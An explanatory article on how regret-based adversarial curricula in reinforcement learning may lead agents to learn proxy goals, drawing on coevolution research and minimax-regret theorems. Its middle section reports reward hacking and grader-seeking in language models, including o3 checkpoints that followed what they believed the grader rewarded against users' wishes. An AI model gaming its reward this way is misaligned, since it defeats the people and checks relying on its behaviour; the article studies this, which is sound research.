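# Can adversarially co-evolved training curricula distort which goals an agent learns?

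## Adversarial curricula, coevolution and learned goals

An adversarial curriculum is a training scheme for a reinforcement-learning agent in which a second system picks the training tasks and favours those the agent does badly on. In reinforcement learning, a reward function chosen by the designer scores what happens when the agent acts in an environment, and the training algorithm makes actions that led to more reward more likely. The usual way to pick tasks, domain randomization, draws them from a fixed distribution, so an agent may spend most of its training on tasks it has already mastered and rarely see uncommon ones. Designers use adversarial curricula to make training more efficient and to expose weaknesses that random sampling would miss.

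Decades earlier, researchers in evolutionary computing tried much the same arrangement, called competitive coevolution, and found that it fails in several characteristic ways. The newer method may fail in the same ways. If it does, the agent might end up less skilled, or it might be skilled but pursue a goal its designer did not want.

### Levels, return and regret

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study a mouse that searches a maze for cheese. A simplified version, enough for the main definitions, is an open five-by-five grid with the mouse in the centre. A level is one fully specified training task, which here means one position for the cheese. The mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, which ends the attempt, and nothing otherwise. The reward counts in full if the mouse arrives on its first move,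 and each further move multiplies it by 0.9. The total discounted reward over an attempt is called the return.

If the cheese is in the top-left corner, four moves away, the best possible return is 0.9³, or 0.729. A mouse that takes eight moves gets 0.9⁷, about 0.478. Regret is the best return any policy (rule for choosing actions) could get on the level, minus the return the mouse gets. The mouse that takes eight moves therefore has a regret of about 0.251, and one that takes four has a regret of zero.

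If the cheese is moved to the top-right corner, also four moves from the centre, a mouse that always walks to the top-left corner and stays there gets no reward, and its regret is 0.729. A mouse that wanders around the middle of the grid and never reaches a corner has the same regret. Regret measures only how much return an agent lost, so it doesn't show that the first mouse navigates perfectly and the second cannot navigate at all.

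The intended goal in this maze, as expressed by the designer's reward, is to reach the cheese. If the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, "go to the top-left corner" is a proxy goal, meaning a different goal that calls for nearly the same behaviour on most training levels. A level with the cheese at the top right is a distinguishing level, because pursuing the proxy there can reduce reward under the intended goal.

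In regret-based environment design, a teacher picks levels on which it estimates that the student, the agent being trained, has high regret. The teacher has to estimate regret because nobody knows the best possible return in a large maze in advance. If the student were the mouse that always goes to the top-left corner, a teacher that actually maximized regret would move the cheese somewhere else. Abdel Sadek and colleagues base their case for the method on this intuition.

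### Hosts and parasites, students and teachers

Competitive coevolution became well known through work on a sorting problem. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of exchanges, each of which compares the entries at two positions in a list and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. For lists of 16 items, researchers had reduced the shortest known network from 65 exchanges in 1962 to 60 in 1969. In *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, Hillis (1990) tried to evolve a network for lists of this size. He started with 65,536 candidate networks, all beginning with the 32 exchanges that open most of the best networks known. In every generation he scored each network by the share of sample lists it sorted correctly, discarded the worse half, and bred the next generation from the rest by recombination and mutation.

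The best network from these runs needed 65 exchanges, no better than the 1962 result. Hillis found two causes. One was that the population settled on decent networks that could not improve without first getting worse. The other was that after the first few generations nearly every viable network passed most of the tests, so the tests gave little information about which networks were better.

He then let the tests evolve too, as a second population called parasites. Each parasite was a group of 10 to 20 test lists, and its score was the number of those lists that a neighbouring network, its host, failed to sort. When a large group of networks shared a flaw, the parasites that exploited it multiplied until the networks changed. The best network now needed 61 exchanges, one more than the record. Comparing only the best result of each set-up is thin evidence, but Hillis also reports that the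 runs with parasites were consistently better and faster. In *Rules of Engagement*, a doctoral thesis on the dynamics of coevolution, Cartlidge (2004) calls this the first successful use of a coevolutionary algorithm for problem-solving.

Coevolution resembles environment design closely enough that *Substitution of the Fittest* (Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge, 2021) describes hosts as learners and parasites as teachers. In both methods, each side's score depends on the other's current state, which makes training scores hard to interpret. A student's average return on the teacher's levels can fall while the student improves, because the levels have become harder, and it can rise because the teacher has run out of hard levels.

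Coevolution works on a population, which can hold many different solutions at once, and selection decides which of them survive. Environment design usually trains one neural network by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to a single set of weights. An adjustment that helps on the current levels can damage what the network learned on earlier ones. Results about populations may therefore not hold for a single network, and they need to be tested there.

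Competitive coevolution and environment design also differ in where the score comes from. O'Reilly, Toutouh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security*, consider competitive coevolution suited to domains that have no outside measure of performance, such as games, where a player can be measured only by its results against other players. In environment design, the reward function stays fixed while the levels change. Hillis's problem is closer to environment design in this respect because it has a fixed outside test. A network that sorts all 65,536 possible sixteen-item lists of zeros and ones will sort any list of sixteen items.

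An outside measure of this kind is quite useful for detecting whether the student is really improving. A designer can set aside a fixed collection of levels and test the student on them periodically. The measure is less useful for determining what the student is trying to do. On any level with the cheese in the top-left corner, a mouse that wants the cheese gets the same reward as a mouse that wants the corner.

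Cartlidge traces the failures of coevolution back to relative scoring, and three of them matter most for environment design:

- **Disengagement** is a loss of training signal because one side beats the other so completely that scores no longer differ. Selection then has nothing to act on, and the populations drift.
- **Focusing**, also called overspecialization, is concentration on a few weaknesses or dimensions of the problem while others are neglected. It produces solutions that beat some opponents and are brittle against the rest.
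- **Cycling** is a return to earlier strategies, so that step-by-step wins add up to no lasting progress. Intransitivity makes it more likely: A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors.

The structure of the problem affects which of these to expect. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge associate disengagement with problems that are easier for one side than for the other, and focusing with problems with several objectives. Training by a teacher can easily have both features. Drawing a hard maze is often much easier than solving one, and a maze can be hard because it is long, is full of dead ends, or has the cheese in an unusual place.

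### The wrong goal and the missing skill

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a proxy goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard demonstration, using a simple platform video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward, 10. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers placed it at random instead, the agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

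Running right and running to the end wall look identical in an ordinary level, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to test which the agent had learned. The agent passed through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. But the critic, the component that predicts future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. The critic and the policy, which chooses the agent's actions, had each learned a different proxy instead of the coin.

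Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agents go for it far more reliably in the test, and more randomization helped further. The same researchers found that randomization helped less in a maze where the cheese lay somewhere within a small region around the upper right corner. The agents kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large. A likely reason is that cheese two squares from the corner barely distinguishes the two goals, whereas a coin in the middle of a level distinguishes them sharply. If so, the number of unusual levels matters less than how much reward the agent loses on them by pursuing the wrong goal.

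The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses CoinRun to explain how a system can draw the wrong lesson from its training, as opposed to being given a goal that was a poor proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found regret-based environment design more resistant to this failure than domain randomization, though not immune. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) put agents through more than 100 different training sequences in mazes. They found that preferences from an early stage persisted after a later stage with a different target, and that swapping the stages could change the final preferences. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports a related result in language models. Successive checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 increasingly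 followed what they believed the grader rewarded, even against the wishes of users or developers.

In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent performs badly in new situations because it lacks the skill. Langosco and colleagues formalize the distinction by comparing two explanations of the path an agent follows on new levels. The first is that the agent is pursuing a goal. To score it, they average the likelihood of the path under each candidate goal, weighted by how plausible each goal was beforehand. The second is that the agent follows a fixed rule with no goal behind it, which they score by averaging over candidate rules in the same way. They define goal misgeneralization as low reward together with a path that the goal explanation fits better. In a small gridworld, this method gave a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to an agent that reliably walked to the target's old position,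 and 0.07 to an agent that had memorized a route and got stuck when its starting square changed. The calculation becomes intractable in large environments, so in practice researchers use tests like the moved coin.

This claim is about the agent's behaviour and does not require the agent to have desires or represent its goal internally. It is useful for predicting what the agent will do on an unfamiliar level.

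Test scores alone can be badly misleading about what a model has learned. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, trained language models on multiple-choice mathematics problems in which the right answer was always option A. On a test with shuffled answers, one model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 31% and chose A 94% of the time. Without the biased training, it scored 82% and chose A 26% of the time. Some of the models still worked out the correct number and then chose A anyway, so a drop in accuracy need not mean that a model has forgotten its mathematics. For Qwen2.5 3B, a simple numerical check found this on 19% of the problems, while another language model judged that it happened on 66%, so its extent is uncertain. Several larger models in the study hardly picked up the habit of choosing A.

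In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) separated behaviour from ability more cleanly by building the separation into their experiment. They prepared a language model that sometimes answered questions under one label and refused them under another, and sometimes did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on the first label alone raised accuracy there from 40% to 63%. On identical questions under the second label, accuracy fell from 40% to zero, although the model still had the ability to answer them. The case is artificial, and refusing a question is not quite a goal, but it shows that training on a narrow set of tasks can change a system's behaviour without removing the underlying skill.

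Most results from coevolution concern capability. A sorting network that leaves a list out of order lacks a comparison it needed, and has not adopted another aim in any useful sense. Evidence that disengagement stalled a population of networks therefore concerns skill, and drawing conclusions about goals from it requires a further argument.

The mouse that heads for the top-left corner might keep or regain that habit in three ways. If the teacher's levels stop yielding a useful signal before one of them moves the cheese, nothing corrects the habit. If the teacher keeps finding regret in long, winding mazes that happen to have cheese in the corner, the mouse gets better at navigating but still heads for the corner. And if levels with displaced cheese drop out of training once the mouse can handle them, the habit may return. These are inferences from the definitions, and no coevolution experiment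 establishes them. One objection is that a regret-seeking teacher should favor the levels where the habit loses the mouse the most reward.

For each breakdown, we can ask whether it occurs when a regret-seeking teacher trains a single network on a fixed reward and, if so, whether it changes the agent's goal or only its skill. A designer can partly answer the first question by tracking training scores and returns on a fixed set of levels. Answering the second requires levels on which a capable agent with the wrong goal would behave visibly differently from a clumsy agent with the right one.

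## How a regret-seeking teacher chooses training levels

Whether the mouse ever meets cheese outside the top-left corner depends on how the teacher scores levels, so the designer has to choose the scoring rule first. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) set out the main options for this rule in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, which also gave the field its usual name, unsupervised environment design.

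### The teacher's objective

Domain randomization is equivalent to a teacher that scores every level the same, whatever the student does on it. Dennis and colleagues match it to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, a rule for decisions under ignorance that treats all possibilities as equally likely. A teacher that looks for levels that minimize the student's return corresponds to Abraham Wald's maximin rule, which judges a choice by its worst outcome. A teacher that maximizes regret corresponds to Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule, which judges a choice by the most it can fall short of the best one available.

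These rules pick different levels for a partly trained mouse. In the hard level below, the cheese is ten moves away. The mouse takes the shortest path on one attempt in four and never reaches the cheese on the others. In the unsolvable level, walls enclose the cheese.

| Level | Best possible return | Student's average return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial (cheese one move away) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
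| Hard but solvable | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Unsolvable | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A teacher that minimizes return picks the unsolvable level, where the mouse learns nothing because no action changes its reward. A teacher that maximizes regret picks the hard level rather than the unsolvable one, where a perfect mouse would also get zero. Sampling the three levels at random would spend two thirds of training on levels where the mouse learns nothing.

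Regret is also higher on the easier of two levels that the student always fails. On such a level, regret equals the best possible return, which is 0.66 if the cheese is five moves away and 0.39 if it is ten. Dennis and colleagues argue that this produces a curriculum, because once the student masters the easiest levels it used to fail, the teacher has to find harder ones. The argument depends on the reward falling with time. If every success earned the same return, all the solvable levels that the student always fails would have equal regret.

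The same researchers compared the two adversarial objectives by having a teacher apply extra forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot. They capped the forces for the first 300 training iterations. After they lifted the cap, the return-minimizing teacher drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training, but the regret-maximizing teacher kept the task feasible.

### PAIRED

The algorithm that Dennis and colleagues proposed, Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED), uses the performance of a second student in place of the unknown best possible return. It trains three networks together: a generator, which acts as the teacher; a protagonist, which is the student the designer wants to train; and an antagonist, which serves as the comparison. In the maze experiments, each round went as follows:

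1. The generator built a maze one object at a time, placing the student's starting point, then the target, then the walls.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each made several attempts at the maze.
3. The algorithm computed the antagonist gap, which is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusted the generator and the antagonist to widen the gap, and the protagonist to narrow it.

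In symbols, with U for the discounted return of an attempt, the estimate is

regret ≈ max U(antagonist's attempts) − mean U(protagonist's attempts).

On a given level, the protagonist's actions don't affect the antagonist's return, so the protagonist can narrow the gap between their returns only by raising its own. The designer's reward therefore still determines what counts as good behaviour.

If neither student can reach the target, the gap is zero, so the generator gets no reward for building impossible mazes. But it also gets no reward for a solvable maze that both students fail. Suppose the protagonist always heads for the top-left corner and the cheese is in the top-right corner. If the antagonist finds the cheese, the gap is 0.73 and the generator learns to build more such levels, but if the antagonist has the same habit, the gap is zero. A shared habit is quite plausible because the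 two students train on the same levels with the same reward, though this is an inference from the formula that Dennis and colleagues did not test.

Because the formula compares one student's best attempt with the other's average, it partly measures inconsistency. If two identical mice each solve the ten-move level one time in four, the formula gives a gap of 0.29 whenever the antagonist succeeds at least once.

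Dennis and colleagues tested their students on mazes designed by people. PAIRED students solved Labyrinth in 40% of attempts and Maze in 18%. Students with a return-minimizing teacher solved them in 10% and 0% of attempts, and students trained on random mazes solved neither.

Later comparisons were less favourable. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues tried PAIRED on a car-racing game in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021). The generator exploited the antagonist's particular strengths, which steered the protagonist towards policies that did badly even on simple tracks. The tracks also gradually became simpler. A generator is also hard to train because it places dozens of objects before it receives any score, and the score gives little indication of which objects mattered.

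### Prioritized level replay

Prioritized level replay avoids this difficulty by drawing levels at random and keeping the useful ones. In the original version, Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, scored each level by how far the student's results departed from its critic's predictions, in either direction. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues replaced this score with an estimate of regret and stopped training the student on levels it was meeting for the first time. Their version, robust prioritized level replay, repeats a short loop:

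1. The algorithm decides at random, with a fixed probability, whether to try a new level or replay an old one.
2. For a new level, it draws one from a random generator, lets the student attempt it and computes a score, but leaves the student's weights unchanged. The level enters the level buffer, a store of fixed size, if its score is high enough.
3. For a replay, it draws a level from the buffer, trains the student on it and updates the level's score.

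The chance of drawing a level from the buffer combines its score and the time since its last use:

P(replay) = (1 − ρ) · P(score) + ρ · P(staleness).

The staleness term favours levels the student has not visited for a long time, whose scores may be out of date. The score term usually depends only on rank, and each level's weight is 1 divided by its rank. In a buffer of three levels, the top one gets 55% of the score-based draws and the others get 27% and 18%. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) uses typical current settings, with a buffer of 50,000 levels, ρ of 0.1 and a replay probability of 0.5. Under this rank weighting, the top 100 levels in a buffer of that size receive about 46% of the score-based draws. Ranking also ignores how far apart the scores are, so a level on which pursuing the wrong goal loses the student nearly all its return gets no more weight than one that narrowly took the same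 rank.

The student runs on new levels without training on them because training on random levels rewards policies that do well on typical levels, even at the expense of rare difficult ones. The appendix to *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* gives an example with returns between 0 and 1, in which the best achievable worst-case regret is 0.5. If half the training uses random levels, the game between student and teacher can settle on a policy with a worst-case regret of almost 0.75.

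Jiang, Dennis and colleagues found that the robust version scored significantly higher than the original on 20 copies of Formula One tracks, with half as many updates to the student. In mazes, both versions needed well under 250 million training steps to surpass PAIRED's results after 3 billion.

However, this kind of teacher can only choose among the levels that its random generator supplies. If the generator always puts the cheese in the top-left corner, the agent will never train on a level with the cheese elsewhere, however the teacher scores levels. If the generator moves the cheese in one level out of 10,000, the algorithm will try 10,000 new levels on average to find one, and that level must then score well enough to enter the buffer.

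### ACCEL

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels (ACCEL), which makes the search less dependent on luck. ACCEL follows the same loop but adds a step after each replay. It makes a few random changes to the level just used, runs the student on the result without training, and stores the edited level if its estimated regret is high. In the maze experiments, ACCEL started from empty rooms, and its edits added or removed walls or moved the target.

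ACCEL is the closest of the three algorithms to Hillis's coevolution. Its buffer plays the role of the parasite population, edits act as mutations, and estimated regret serves as the fitness that decides which levels survive. The main difference is that ACCEL trains a single network, whereas Hillis evolved a population of hosts.

ACCEL's typical success rate on test mazes was close to 100%, compared with less than 80% for robust prioritized level replay. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used both algorithms to test whether regret-based training prevents goal misgeneralization.

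ACCEL relies on regret varying smoothly, so that a small edit to a high-regret level usually gives another high-regret level. A proxy goal can break this assumption. The mouse that always goes to the top-left corner has no regret when the cheese is there, but moving the cheese a few squares off its route makes it lose the entire return. An easy level with the cheese in the corner would therefore never enter the buffer, so ACCEL would not edit it. ACCEL might still move the cheese by chance when editing a maze that scores highly for another reason, such as its length. Once the buffer contains one such level, further edits can produce many similar ones. This argument is based on how the algorithm works, not on an experiment.

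### What the regret estimates measure

Prioritized level replay and ACCEL have no antagonist, so they estimate regret from the student's own attempts and its critic. The critic's prediction of the return from situation s is V(s). At each step t, the prediction error is

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

where rₜ is the reward at that step and γ is the discount factor, 0.9 for the mouse. A positive error means that the step turned out better than the critic predicted. The most common estimate, positive value loss, is

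(1/T) Σₜ max( Σₖ₌ₜ…T (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ , 0 ).

T is the length of the attempt, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much weight later errors receive. The inner sum measures how much better the rest of the attempt went than the critic predicted at step t. The formula replaces negative values with zero and averages the results over all steps.

The other common estimate, maximum Monte Carlo, replaces the result of the current attempt with the best return the student has ever had on the level, R_max:

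(1/T) Σₜ ( R_max − V(sₜ) ).

This score is closer to the definition of regret because it uses the student's own highest return so far in place of the best possible return. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues introduced it because positive value loss depends heavily on the current policy, which may be poor. A single lucky success keeps the score high until the student's expected return rises to match it.

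The table below gives all three estimates for the ten-move level and for an unsolvable level. To keep the arithmetic simple, it scores only the first step of each attempt, sets λ to 1 and assumes the critic correctly predicts the student's average return. In the first two rows, the antagonist takes the shortest path at least once.

| Student's record on the level | True regret | Antagonist gap | Positive value loss | Maximum Monte Carlo |
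|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the shortest path | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Succeeds one time in four | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| Never succeeds, though it could | 0.39 | 0.39 if the antagonist solves it, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never succeeds, because it is impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third row matters most for a student with the wrong goal. True regret is highest there, but the two estimates that rely on the student's own record are zero, because that record doesn't distinguish a solvable level from an impossible one. A mouse that always follows its route to the top-left corner produces this record when the cheese is elsewhere. Some exploration during training would help, since the mouse might occasionally find the cheese by chance. In practice, the critic is also often wrong, and *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) found that the usual estimates followed the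 student's success rate more closely than its regret.

### What the equilibrium result guarantees

The theoretical case for regret rests on a result about a game between the student and the teacher. A minimax-regret policy is one whose worst regret over all the available levels is as small as possible:

π* ∈ arg min_π max_θ Regret(π, θ),

where π ranges over policies and θ over levels. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. If the teacher's payoff is the student's true regret, and student and teacher are at a Nash equilibrium, then the student is playing a minimax-regret policy. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues proved this for robust prioritized level replay, and Parker-Holder and colleagues extended it to ACCEL.

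PAIRED needs an extra condition because it has three players. Dennis and colleagues require the generator and antagonist to jointly play their best response to the protagonist, so that they couldn't widen the gap even by changing together. Suppose neither student can open locked doors. The generator gains nothing by adding a locked door, because both students would fail, and the antagonist gains nothing by learning to open doors that never appear. If both changed together, however, they could produce a large gap. The joint condition lets the proof treat the pair as one player in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss. Without it, an equilibrium guarantees only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist is poor.

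None of these proofs shows that training reaches an equilibrium. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues say so explicitly, and Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that training several learners together may not converge. The proofs also assume that the teacher maximizes true regret. If it maximizes positive value loss instead, the teacher and agent are playing a different game, whose equilibrium need not give a minimax-regret policy.

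Even a minimax-regret policy does not necessarily solve every solvable level. Dennis and colleagues prove that it does if some single policy succeeds wherever success is possible, and if the gap between the returns for success and the returns for failure is wider than the spread within either group. The mouse's failures all earn zero, so its successes must all earn more than 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, this holds only if every success takes at most seven moves. With a factor of 0.999, the limit is 693. A designer who chooses a discount factor to speed up learning may therefore remove the guarantee without noticing.

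The guarantee also applies only to the levels the teacher can choose. *Unsupervised Environment Design for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, an online overview by researchers in the field, points out that on a finite set of levels a student can achieve zero regret by recognizing each level and memorizing its solution. Such a student has a minimax-regret policy for that set but may fail on levels outside it.

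The overview also describes how a teacher can teach a misleading association. In its example, an agent searches caves for an exit, and in the caves that matter, plants grow near exits while lava lies deep inside. If levels with lava near the exit are harder for the agent, the teacher could build many of them, and the agent would learn to search in the wrong places. The same freedom to rearrange levels also lets the teacher break a false association, as when it moves the cheese out of the corner.

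### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

Robust prioritized level replay and ACCEL remain standard, and many recent methods keep the level buffer while changing how they score or sample it. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, replaced the ranking rule with a probability distribution over the buffer, which the teacher adjusts by gradient steps. If y lists the probabilities and s the scores of the levels for the current student, the teacher maximizes

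y · s + αH(y),

where H is entropy, a measure of how evenly the distribution spreads, and α sets its importance. Without the entropy term, the teacher would put all its weight on the highest-scoring level. For the trivial, hard and unsolvable levels in the first table, an α of 0.1 would give the hard level about 90% of the training, and an α of 1 would give it about 40%.

The entropy term also makes the teacher much easier to analyse. Monette and colleagues prove that an idealized version of their algorithm finds a policy that small adjustments can barely improve. This is a weaker guarantee than reaching the minimax-regret policy. Their experiments departed from the proof's assumptions, for example by replacing levels in the buffer during training. In simple mazes, where they could calculate exact regret, scoring levels by it gave much better results on the students' worst levels than any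 other method. In XLand-Minigrid, a more varied set of grid tasks, their method beat earlier ones only when it scored levels by learnability, which favours levels that the student solves some of the time.

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) changes both the score and the generator. Its score, maximised negative advantage, is meant to detect missed opportunities. If the critic's prediction rises from 0.1 to 0.3 when the mouse enters a corridor, and the mouse then turns back and fails, a better policy could apparently have obtained more. Positive value loss gives this attempt a low score because it ended worse than predicted. The paper's generator builds only the part of the maze that the student is about to see, so it can receive a score for each part instead of one for the whole maze.

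Mead and colleagues tested the changes in mazes with a key and a locked door, where only a small share of random levels actually required the key. Prioritized level replay did extremely poorly with either of the usual estimates, but with the new score it became the best of the methods that used a buffer. The new generator did better still, and its lead grew in larger mazes, although training took about four times as long. They measured only success rates, but levels that expose a proxy goal may be just as rare among random levels, so the results suggest that the choice of score could also matter a good deal for which goals an agent learns.

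Other recent work moves further from regret. *PACE* (2026) scores a level by provisionally updating the student and measuring how much its parameters change, on the grounds that regret can select levels too hard for the student's current stage. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses the learnability score because exact regret cannot be computed in complex environments.

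The broadest recent comparison found mixed evidence that these methods help. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, trained five simulated four-legged robots with 14 curricula, using eight numbers to describe the slopes, stairs, gaps and other features of each terrain. They tested every robot on four sets of terrain and recorded which curricula were best or statistically indistinguishable from the best. A simple curriculum that moves robots to harder terrain once they succeed often enough was in this leading group for 13 of the 20 combinations of robot and test set, and ACCEL was in it for 11. Robust prioritized level replay and domain randomization over the full range of terrains were never in the leading group.

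On one robot, the Unitree Go1, agents trained with domain randomization over the full range succeeded on 35% of fairly easy random terrains, compared with 46% for robust prioritized level replay and 54% for ACCEL. Random sampling restricted to easy terrain, which uses no teacher, reached 62%. On unfamiliar structured terrain, however, it scored 39% against ACCEL's 45%. Since ACCEL also starts from easy levels, some of the benefit that researchers attribute to its regret score may come from its starting point. An easy random curriculum is therefore a useful control for measuring what the teacher contributes.

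PAIRED did poorly on every robot except Spot, where all the methods had low success rates, and took nearly twice as long to run. In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had proposed improving PAIRED by encouraging more random behaviour and having the students imitate each other. In Gilewicz and colleagues' benchmark, having only the protagonist imitate the antagonist made almost no difference on the fairly easy terrains. Imitation in both directions gave the best results on Spot but a success rate of 0.2% on another robot, the Go2.

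Levels that the student has never solved remain a problem for the newer scores. Mead and colleagues give such levels a score of zero because the critic might otherwise overestimate what is possible on an unsolvable one. Learnability is also zero on these levels. So if a mouse has never reached displaced cheese, neither score leads the teacher to replay the levels that would correct it.

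## Does minimax regret teach the intended goal? The proof and the experiment

A teacher that could measure regret exactly would not miss the levels with displaced cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used this observation to prove a theorem about which goals a student can end up pursuing, then tested how close existing algorithms come to this ideal. In most of their experiments, regret-based training taught the intended goal under conditions where domain randomization taught the proxy. It did badly in one environment when the teacher had to estimate regret from samples, and elsewhere when levels that expose the proxy became too rare.

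### What the proxy goal costs on a level

The proofs scale returns to between 0 and 1 and sort levels by how much return under the intended goal an agent can lose by optimizing for the proxy goal. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. It is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best return under the intended goal by more than C.

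A maze with cheese in the top-left corner is non-distinguishing, since the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese. A maze with the cheese elsewhere, behind solid walls, is also non-distinguishing, because every policy earns nothing there. A maze in which the mouse can reach the cheese but not the corner is distinguishing, because all policies are then equally good at the proxy goal, including one that avoids the cheese. A corner-seeking mouse might still wander into the cheese and lose little reward. The definition therefore covers levels where pursuing the proxy can lose reward, whether or not a particular student does.

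Let α be the share of C-distinguishing levels in the training distribution and β the share in deployment, with β > α. All other levels in both distributions are non-distinguishing. The worrying case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1, so that the student rarely sees displaced cheese until it is deployed.

A large value of C is realistic for these mazes. In the experiments, the discount factor was 0.999 and each attempt lasted at most 128 steps, so the best return on any solvable level was at least 0.88. A mouse that stayed in the corner when it could have reached the cheese received none of this return.

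### Why a good average return is not enough

Training rarely finds the best policy exactly. Let ε be the optimization error, meaning that training may stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. Now take a mouse that follows the proxy goal on every level and, on each C-distinguishing level, does so in a way that costs it more than C. It loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1, the whole return, on the others. Therefore

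average loss in training ≤ (1 − α) · 0 + α · 1 = α,

average loss in deployment > (1 − β) · 0 + β · C = βC.

If α is at most ε, this mouse is within the tolerance, so training may stop at it even though it will lose more than βC in deployment.

Suppose one training level in 100 has displaced cheese (α = 0.01) and every deployment level does (β = 1). Suppose also that training gets within 0.02 of the best average return (ε = 0.02) and that ignoring displaced cheese lowers the return by more than 0.8 (C = 0.8). The corner-seeking mouse then loses at most 0.01 in training, which is half the tolerance ε, but more than 0.8 in deployment.

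This result shows only that training could stop at such a policy. Whether it stops there depends on which policies a network learns most easily, and the proof makes no assumption about that.

Extending the paper's arithmetic one step shows how much extra distinguishing levels help. If these levels make up a share α of training and the student's average training loss is at most ε, its average loss on them is at most ε/α. With ε at 0.02 and α at 0.01, that limit is 2, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 1. Raising α to 0.1 lowers the limit to 0.2. A designer who trains on a fixed distribution therefore needs ε to be much smaller than α, but usually knows neither number.

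### Why a low worst-case regret is enough

The proof for minimax regret is just as short. Assume that the student can see the whole level. Some policy then plays optimally on every level, because it can do whatever is best on each one separately, and its regret is zero everywhere. The lowest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero, and a policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on every level. Its regret over any deployment distribution is an average of these numbers, so it is also at most ε:

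loss in deployment ≤ worst regret on any level ≤ ε.

In the example, the corner-seeking mouse has a regret of more than 0.8 on levels with displaced cheese. This is more than 40 times the tolerance of 0.02, so the mouse's policy is not an approximate minimax-regret policy. Any approximate minimax-regret policy loses at most 0.02 in deployment. This bound does not depend on α or β, and a designer can apply it without knowing the proxy goal.

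Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within ε of the best return on every possible distribution of levels must be an ε-minimax-regret policy. A designer who wants protection against every shift in the levels therefore needs exactly these policies, whatever the training method.

However, the same ε is a much stricter requirement in the second theorem. In the first it limits an average over training levels, and in the second it limits the regret on the worst level. A student could lose its entire return on one level in 50 and still have an average loss of 0.02. The comparison between the theorems shows that goal misgeneralization would be impossible on the levels covered if training could push worst-case regret that low. It leaves open whether training can do this, and it doesn't show that equal training effort would produce equal values of ε.

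The guarantee also concerns return, so it excludes a clumsy mouse as firmly as a corner-seeking one.

### Imperfect teachers and hidden levels

Real teachers find levels with high regret, but not always the highest. Suppose that every student policy's regret on the teacher's levels is within η of its worst regret on any level. Suppose also that training brings the student within ε of the lowest regret achievable against this teacher. A perfect student would have zero regret, so the actual student has at most ε on the teacher's levels. Its worst regret on any level is at most η higher, so the bound on its loss in deployment becomes ε + η.

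The condition on η must hold for every policy, including the corner-seeking one. If a teacher offers only mazes with cheese in the corner, the corner-seeking mouse has no regret on those mazes and more than 0.8 on others, so η must be greater than 0.8. The bound then allows a loss of more than 0.82 and no longer excludes the failure it was supposed to prevent. More generally, the bound gives no useful guarantee if an agent can lose the whole return on levels the teacher misses.

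A designer therefore cannot estimate η by checking how well the teacher challenges students that already seek the cheese. The teacher might find the longest and most confusing maze for each of them and still fail to find the mazes where a corner-seeking student goes wrong.

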